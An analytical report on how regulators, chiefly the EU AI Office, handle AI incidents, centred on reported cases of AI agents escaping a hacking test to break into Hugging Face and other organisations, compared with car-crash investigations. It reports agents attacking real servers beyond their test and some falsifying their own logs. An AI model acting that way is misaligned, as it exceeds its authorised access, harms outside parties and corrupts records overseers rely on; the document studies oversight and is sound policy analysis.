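The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

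The European Commission took its first formal step within a month of gaining its new powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had questioned dozens of companies, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). The questions covered security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Because the requests went to so many companies, they were closer to an industry survey than to an investigation of a company suspected of wrongdoing.

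Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic public on October 14. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Also on October 14, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a conference in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests, but she did not name the companies.

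It is not entirely clear from the reports whether the two developers got new requests in October or whether the news was about the August requests. Stanciuc dates the requests to October and, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organizations based in the EU. Those questions would make little sense for most of the 30 companies, so a second, narrower round of requests seems more likely.

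Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel in the week before the Euronews story. Its experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert, which is one of the grounds on which the office can evaluate a model.

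Soares wrote in September that Brussels had admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. A missing report is easier to prove than a badly designed test, since investigators only have to show that an event met the Act's definition and that the company knew about it and didn't report it.

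Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings against both developers could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the developers' replies to its requests. It had published no findings against either company.

Formal proceedings would probably take a long time. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. An AI case could move faster because OpenAI has already published much of the evidence, but having to interpret a new law for the first time could slow the Commission down.

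The AI Office is small for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission had proposed adding 38 people. McNeil described this expansion as already under way, but according to Soares the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

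### Does the AI Act cover a test that went wrong?

The argument that the Act does not apply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agents broke into outside systems while their developers were testing them.
2. The Act does not apply to testing that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service.
3. Therefore, the Act does not apply to the break-ins.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. Scannell also said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

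The second premise follows the law closely. Article 2(8), in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law, confirms that this includes research aimed at a commercial product, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception doesn't easily answer Scannell, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory and neither developer planned to attack a real company.

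Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act does exclude testing, but only before a model goes on the market. If any of the three Claude models that broke into real organizations was already on the EU market when Anthropic tested it, the exclusion would not clearly cover that test. The same question applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other main model in the Hugging Face attack. Investigators would have to compare each model's release date with the date of its test.

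Commission officials have given two different answers to Scannell's argument. One official, who spoke to Euronews anonymously, conceded that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reported that the Commission likens this to a virus escaping from a lab.

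The comparison with a leaked virus is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Under EU product law, a company places a product on the market by supplying it commercially, and a lab that leaks a virus hasn't supplied it to anyone. Effects on European customers would show that the incident mattered, but not that OpenAI had released the research model.

The other answer relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Virkkunen likewise told reporters in July that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on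 Cybersecurity*). On this view, a company that sells models in Europe must also address the dangers it creates while building them. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

This is a better argument than the one about escapes, because it rests on the wording of a duty that both companies already have. It still needs another step in OpenAI's case, because the duty concerns particular models and OpenAI did not sell the research model. The Commission could argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the same test, or try to show that the Act covers the research model itself.

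*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the duty to manage risks before release separately from the question of whether the Act covers models that stay inside a company. It concludes that the Act arguably covers a model that a company uses internally, unless the company built and used it solely for scientific research. Testing before any internal use arguably remains outside the law. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is exempt.

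OpenAI could reply that the model existed only for research. Investigators would then want to know whether staff had also used it for ordinary work or to build commercial products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how much the AI Office can do before a model is released.

Scannell is probably right about a model that a company has only tested. But that conclusion doesn't extend to a whole company that sells other advanced models, especially if one of them took part in the incident. The Commission therefore has its best chance with GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models, even though the research model caused most of the damage.

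Even if the Act applies, the timing may limit the penalty. The developers already had duties under the Act in July, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that fining them for earlier conduct would punish them retroactively. The Commission might answer that inadequate risk assessment continued after that date. A misleading reply to an October request would not raise this timing problem, so the companies' answers could expose them to more legal risk than the break-ins did.

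### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI more than a year before the AI Act became law. The immediate trigger was the ChatGPT data leak of March 20, 2023, which the FTC later asked about too. Ten days after the leak, the Garante used an emergency power under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's personal data and didn't check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

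The block lasted four weeks. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after it published more about how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

The Garante's full investigation led to a €15 million fine, announced in December 2024, almost 21 months after the emergency order. Among other violations, the Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

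The temporary order therefore changed ChatGPT more than the completed investigation did. It worked because OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market and the Garante had asked for changes the company could build in a few weeks. But the Garante imposed the order before OpenAI had a full chance to respond, and users across Italy lost the service. Taking a model off the EU market under Article 93 could put similar pressure on a developer, but only if the model has customers there.

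### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the images appeared to show children. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act. The act lets Ofcom compel a company to answer questions and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Two days after the investigation opened, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

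Other authorities used existing laws. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for about two to three weeks. On January 26 the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. Britain's privacy regulator began investigating X and xAI on February 3, the same day French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris as part of an older criminal inquiry. Ireland's privacy regulator opened its own investigation two weeks later.

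These regulators could move quickly partly because anyone could see what Grok had posted. Officials did not need the company's logs to suspect a violation. In the Hugging Face incident, the most important evidence was in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI decided which parts to publish.

Ofcom also said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers images that people share on a social network but does not cover every kind of chatbot. The privacy regulator could investigate xAI because its law concerns the use of personal data, wherever that happens. Overlapping inquiries were useful in this case because one regulator could investigate a company that another could not.

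X restricted Grok before any of these investigations had produced a finding. It was responding to both the threat of penalties and public anger, and the timing makes it hard to tell how much each mattered. Ofcom welcomed the restrictions but kept its investigation open, and in early February it warned that such cases can take months.

### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge attack

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. Ten days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to because it saw no credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone.

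Canada had no law that required OpenAI to report the account. Its privacy law lets a company give the authorities personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but leaves the decision to the company. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, called OpenAI's representatives to a meeting in Ottawa on February 24. He had no legal power to make them come, although the press usually said he had "summoned" them.

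Solomon complained after the meeting that OpenAI had offered no substantial new safety measures. Two days later, the company promised to loosen its criteria for contacting the police, set up a direct channel to Canadian law enforcement and get better at spotting banned users who return. It acknowledged that it would have reported the attacker's account under the new rules. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account. In April, Sam Altman apologized to the town.

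The government got this result within a week of the *Journal*'s story, without a subpoena or a fine. OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate, since eight people were dead and Canadian politicians were openly discussing new laws. But the result depends on OpenAI's willingness to keep its promise, and no regulator had the job of checking that it did. More reports to the police could prevent an attack, but they could also lead officers to visit people who had only been writing fiction or venting. OpenAI wrote the new criteria itself, so outsiders have little say in what it reports.

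The meeting in Ottawa was also a poor way to find out why OpenAI's staff made their decision. British Columbia's chief coroner later announced a public inquest into the deaths. The inquest can call witnesses and recommend changes but cannot find anyone legally responsible. It comes closer to a safety investigation than the other responses in Italy, Britain and Canada.

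## What did investigators learn from earlier accidents with automated systems?

Investigators have explained crashes of automated vehicles in much more detail than anyone has yet explained the Hugging Face incident. Three cases show how: an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a long series of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, and a driverless Cruise taxi that dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. In each case, data from the vehicles showed most of what the software had done. The harder questions were about people's decisions, such as why Uber had switched off its test cars' factory-fitted emergency brakes, or why Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the government.

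| Case | Time from event to finding | Evidence that settled the cause | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | 20 months | System logs, cabin video, phone records | Uber rebuilt its testing program |
| Tesla Autopilot, first fatal US crash in May 2016 | 16 months for the accident board; over seven years for a recall | Logs and video from hundreds of crashes | Recall of 2 million cars |
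| Cruise, October 2023 | 5 weeks for the company's recall filing; under 4 months for an outside report | System logs and camera video | Cruise lost its permits and later closed its taxi business |

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the main US accident board for transportation. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine regulators as well as companies. The board criticized both Arizona and the federal road-safety regulator over the Uber crash. But it is not independent of the president, who nominates its members. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown.

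According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees to investigate roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. It therefore invites organizations with useful expertise to join an investigation as "parties". Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were parties to the Uber investigation. A party's engineers can explain what a line in a log means, which an outsider might take weeks to work out. The Board's rules do not allow lawyers or insurers to take part.

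To limit a company's influence over an investigation of itself, the Board lets parties help gather facts but decides the cause on its own. A party also gives up control over publicity. In April 2018 the Board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about the crash without permission. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

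A company that isn't taking part in an investigation still has to hand over evidence. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, inspect records and equipment, and ask a federal court to enforce its demands. If the event turns out to be a crime, the FBI or the police take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

Federal law also bars anyone from using any part of a Board report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies and witnesses a reason to talk. But courts generally admit the factual reports that the Board's staff write, so a victim's lawyer can use the facts and has to argue the cause separately. The ban doesn't mention criminal trials.

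The NTSB cannot order anyone to make changes. It sends recommendations with a letter asking for a reply within 90 days, then publicly grades the reply. A grade of "Open – Unacceptable Response" is about the closest it can come to penalizing a recipient.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an experimental Uber driving system was controlling a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, when the car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

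NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last seconds from the system's logs:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which senses objects with laser light, classified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still |
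| 3.9 | Vehicle, traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the system recognized an emergency but held off braking |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
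| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, which would have taken about 2.1 seconds of full braking from 44 mph. But Uber had designed the software to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

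Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so they added a one-second delay, called "action suppression", before any emergency braking. If the car could still avoid a crash after the delay, it would brake as hard as its settings allowed, at about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. If it couldn't, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

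A simple calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had braked at its maximum setting 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph. The calculation ignores the time that brakes take to build up force, and Uber had also limited how sharply braking could increase, so the real reduction in speed would have been smaller unless Uber changed that setting too.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber turned it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. With its automatic braking on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect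 sensors, but a British research center's track test of the same model supported its finding.

### The operator and the company

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet operators used to report problems, but its data showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Records that police obtained from a streaming service showed a television program playing on her phone for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash.

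The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed, as did Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while probably impaired by methamphetamine. Uber's automated driving unit had over 1,000 staff but no safety division or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video. Its occasional checks over about ten months showed that 18 operators had broken the phone rule.

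The order of these causes is debatable. The Board itself concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that they get worse at it as the system works better. Vasquez had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. A design that depends on people doing something they are known to do badly seems at least as important a cause as the operator.

Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. But Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years of supervised probation. The Board's report contains far more about why the crash happened than the criminal case established.

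### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The company resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. It had removed the braking delay, left the Volvo's built-in automatic braking on and changed the software to account for pedestrians anywhere. It also hired safety managers and let any employee request a halt to testing. Uber simulated the crash with its newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

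Uber made these changes 11 months before the Board published its report. Investigators had met with Uber to raise problems as they found them, and the company had paid for an outside review, so it's hard to say how much credit the Board deserves. An investigation can make a difference before investigators publish their findings, but only if the company is willing to listen.

Regulators did less in response to the Board's recommendations. The Board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter three months later. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to judge such assessments and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency. By April 2026, NTSB's *Advanced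 Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations as "Open – Unacceptable Response". It listed the two recommendations to Arizona as "Await Response", more than six years after the Board sent them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that Uber finish building a formal system for managing safety. By the time the Board closed the recommendation in April 2024, another company had bought Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

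### Tesla and the two agencies

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full). In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

Two agencies investigated the crash and reached different conclusions. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, partly because it expected drivers to pay attention. In September 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed both drivers but also found that Autopilot's design had let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods. It urged six carmakers to restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and to improve how they detect inattention.

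Regulators and accident investigators disagreed about foreseeable misuse. A regulator can call a car sound if it works as its manual describes, but an accident investigator is more likely to ask how drivers will actually use it.

By March 2019 the Board had begun investigating four crashes involving partial automation (NTSB, 2021). In 2020, after the Mountain View investigation, it lowered its rating of Tesla's response to the two Williston recommendations to "unacceptable", according to ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*. The Board also recommended that NHTSA examine whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk. In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) asked the Board to close that recommendation.

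NHTSA changed course in August 2021, when it opened a defect investigation after 11 crashes into scenes with stopped emergency vehicles. Its staff eventually reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside about half, for instance because the other driver was at fault or the data was too thin, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.
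- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road.
- In 111, the driver seemed to have turned off the automatic steering without meaning to, while the car kept its speed.

For 109 of the head-on crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In most of the crashes where investigators could check the driver's reactions, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were attentive, so the requirements were too weak.

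NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and found that Tesla was an outlier. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off when the driver corrected it, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency objected to the name "Autopilot" as well, because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

To find a defect, NHTSA only had to show an unreasonable risk, and hundreds of avoidable crashes with the same pattern are good evidence of such a risk. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The analysis doesn't prove that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because Tesla's data had too many gaps to give reliable crash rates with and without it.

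### The recall and whether it worked

Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on December 12, 2023, more than six years after the Board's first report on the problem. The company said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. It sent the fix as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update enlarged some warnings, checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain conditions and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

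NHTSA closed the defect investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether the fix worked, the same day. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, including all three types it had identified before. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) also reported a test in which its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The fix also included a simpler way to switch on Autopilot, meant to reduce confusion, but this setting was optional on cars already sold, and drivers could turn the setting off while driving.

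Twenty crashes among 2 million cars can't show by themselves that the fix failed, so the agency demanded weekly mileage figures for cars with and without the update to compare their crash rates. The query was still open more than a year later. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update. Installing software is easier than getting it to change how people behave, so a high installation rate is weaker evidence of success here than in a recall for a faulty air bag, where the replacement part is known to work.

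In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began checking whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's driverless taxis from breaking the rules around school buses, according to a news item alongside CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

### Mandatory crash reporting

NHTSA could find a pattern in Tesla's crashes partly because companies had to report them. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that covers both driver assistance and fully automated driving. A company must report a crash if the system was on within the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or went to the hospital, or an air bag went off. Companies originally had one day after learning of a serious crash to file the first report, and NHTSA extended this to five days in 2025. California separately gives companies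 with testing permits ten days to report any collision that causes injury or property damage.

The order gave investigators many more cases. NHTSA's main analysis of Tesla covered 446 crashes from more than four and a half years. The agency then gathered another 510 through the order in about one year. The order doesn't explain the whole increase, because more Teslas were on the road by then. For some of the 510 crashes, the agency had only Tesla's written description.

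A company can report only the crashes it knows about, so one with poor monitoring can look safer than one with good monitoring. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic data when an air bag or similar device went off, which happens in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. Most of its rivals relied on customers to tell them. The NTSB found in 2026, after fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that Ford had no way to learn of reportable crashes involving its driver-assistance system. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes.

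### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers explained the car's behavior fairly quickly. Cruise's software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a collision of that kind. A side camera had recorded part of the woman's legs, but the software did not correctly identify her as a person under the car. Cruise described the basic fault in a recall filing on November 7 and recalled all 950 of its cars. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to study the crash, published a fuller analysis in January 2024.

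Establishing what Cruise had told the government took much longer. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before company representatives met with officials on October 3. In several meetings, the representatives planned to let the full video show officials what had happened, but internet problems apparently interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's written crash report to NHTSA also left it out. Cruise gave reporters an account in which the taxi hit the woman and stopped.

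Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the whole video. Within two days of the suspension, Cruise had stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the next month.

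Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Its report, released in January 2024 together with Exponent's, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to deceive regulators.

Federal officials later took a harsher view of the written reports. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. That November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met the terms. The law firm that ran the company's own investigation had good access and wrote a report candid enough to embarrass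 its clients, but its conclusion was more lenient than the government's on the question with the most legal risk.

The fines were very small compared with the billions of dollars General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm, because it could no longer carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

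### Why investigators could find the causes

Without the logs, the Uber investigation would have depended heavily on Vasquez's account, which was wrong. No federal rule required Uber to keep the logs. The company recorded everything because it wanted the data to develop its system. NTSB staff have complained for years that carmakers do not have to record how their automation was operating before a crash, so investigators get only what the manufacturer chose to save.

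Investigators also need the expertise to use the data. NHTSA had its own test track and specialists in driver behavior, so it could check Tesla's fix itself instead of relying on the company's account. The Board had fewer people and borrowed expertise from the parties. California's motor vehicle department could act without understanding Cruise's software, but it needed the full video, which it got only after another agency revealed that there was more footage.

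Permits explain much of the difference in how quickly officials acted. Arizona halted Uber's tests in eight days, and California stopped Cruise in 22. Tesla needed no permit because it was selling an option on an ordinary car, and its case took the longest by far. It was also the hardest case, with hundreds of crashes and a human driver partly responsible for most of them. But Tesla could keep selling cars with Autopilot while NHTSA gathered evidence, whereas Uber and Cruise had to satisfy officials before they could return to the streets where they had been stopped.

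### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The Uber and OpenAI cases are most comparable in the decisions the companies made. Uber switched off a safety system to test its own, relied on one person as a backup and rarely looked at the video that would have shown that person failing. OpenAI turned off safeguards for a hacking test, relied on a sandbox with a route to the internet and let the test continue after an alert. An investigator could examine the staff messages, staffing and risk assessments behind OpenAI's decisions much as the Board did at Uber.

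This kind of investigation works less well for an AI agent's software. Engineers had written the rule that delayed Uber's brakes, so investigators could find it, see when it took effect and ask why it existed. Nobody wrote a rule telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. That behavior came from training, and investigators may not be able to tell from a log of an agent's actions which part of the training was responsible. Unlike Uber's car, the agents wrote out their reasoning, but such reasoning can be incomplete.

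Incidents involving AI agents are also harder to repeat than car crashes. Uber could rerun a crash involving one car and one pedestrian with new software and see whether the car braked. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents attacked real servers while trading advice, so a rerun would probably go differently each time. Both agencies judged whether a crash was avoidable by asking whether an attentive driver could have avoided it. Investigators have no equivalent standard for AI agents.

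Logs from AI agents are also less trustworthy than those from Uber's car, which recorded its own mistakes and could not hide them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records. Investigators would need copies of the logs that the agents could not access, and would have to confirm that these copies existed before relying on anything else.

A crash is also hard to miss because it happens in a known place, usually with witnesses, and police often come. An AI agent can enter and leave a server without the server's owner noticing, or the owner can notice without knowing whose agent it was, as happened to Hugging Face for several days. A reporting rule for cars can use simple triggers, such as an air bag going off, but California's AI law has no trigger that simple for an escape that injures nobody.

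Of the powers officials used after earlier accidents, suspending a permit is the hardest to apply to incidents like OpenAI's. California could stop Cruise because the company needed the state's permission to use public roads. OpenAI didn't need a permit to run its test on its own computers, so officials had none to suspend when the agents got out.

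## Do these inquiries produce useful findings?

Government inquiries into AI incidents have uncovered a few new facts, but by early December 2026 no official investigator had published an independent account of why an incident happened. Most of the inquiries were less than six months old. Finished inquiries in other fields show what these could achieve. Companies and agencies carry out most of the US accident board's recommendations, though often years later, and a federal review of a breach at Microsoft led the company to correct a mistaken public explanation.

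Usefulness can mean four different things, and each gives a test:

- The inquiry adds facts that were not already public.
- It explains the cause well enough for other companies to avoid the same mistake.
- Someone adopts its recommendations.
- Similar incidents become rarer.

An inquiry can explain an incident or get changes made without doing both. The accident board's report on the Uber crash explained the cause in detail, but the federal road-safety regulator rejected its main recommendations. Italy's inquiry led to changes to ChatGPT within weeks but didn't explain any technical failure.

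### Why fewer repeat incidents are hard to measure

The fourth test matters most, but investigators can rarely apply it because nobody knows what would have happened without the inquiry. A company that has suffered an embarrassing breach will usually change its practices anyway. Serious incidents are also rare, so a quiet year may only be luck. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), admits in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* that the agency's full impact is difficult to quantify, because it measures success in accidents that don't happen. In 2008 the NTSB said it did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations.

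An inquiry or a reform can also change how readily people report incidents. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected pilots and air traffic controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a safety group called the Global Aviation Information Network, reports that Danish controllers had been reporting about 15 cases a year of aircraft flying too close together, and that they reported 40 to 50 in the first year under the new law. The number rose because controllers were reporting cases they would once have kept quiet about, not because Danish airspace had become more dangerous.

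Something similar probably happened with AI in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI disclosed far more incidents after July than before, but several were already months old. The number of disclosed incidents can't show whether any inquiry has made AI agents safer.

### How often recipients adopt recommendations

The NTSB keeps unusually good records of whether recipients carry out its recommendations. It has made more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967 and closed more than 13,000 of them. It reports that recipients carried out 82% of the closed ones.

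That figure excludes open recommendations. At the end of 2025, federal transportation agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had 62 of them, more than any other agency. The NTSB often closes a recommendation as a failure only when the recipient makes clear that it won't act, so an agency that keeps promising to consider a recommendation can keep it out of the failure rate for years.

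The count also gives easy and hard recommendations equal weight. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring charter airlines to adopt formal safety management systems, which the NTSB had repeatedly requested. In 2025 the federal pipeline regulator published a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt such systems, as the NTSB had also asked. Each counts as one success, though the bulletin was not binding.

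The acceptance rate for NTSB safety recommendations was 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, according to the agency's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). The rates are so steady that they are almost certainly cumulative, so even a bad decade would barely change them. For 2025 alone, the annual report lists 113 recommendations closed successfully and 12 unsuccessfully, a rate of 90%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals for the same year, 67 and 9, but a similar rate of 88%.

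An independent study, *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025), gives a less favorable count. It followed all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025, recipients had satisfied the NTSB on 80 of them, or 43%. The NTSB had closed 29 as failures and nine for other reasons, such as the recipient no longer existing. The other 69 were still open at least five years after the NTSB issued them. The closed recommendations took an average of 1,381 days to close, or almost four years.

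The 43% figure covers only aviation and will rise as the NTSB closes more of the open cases, but it is a better guide than 82% to what an investigator can expect within a few years. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them after another crash.

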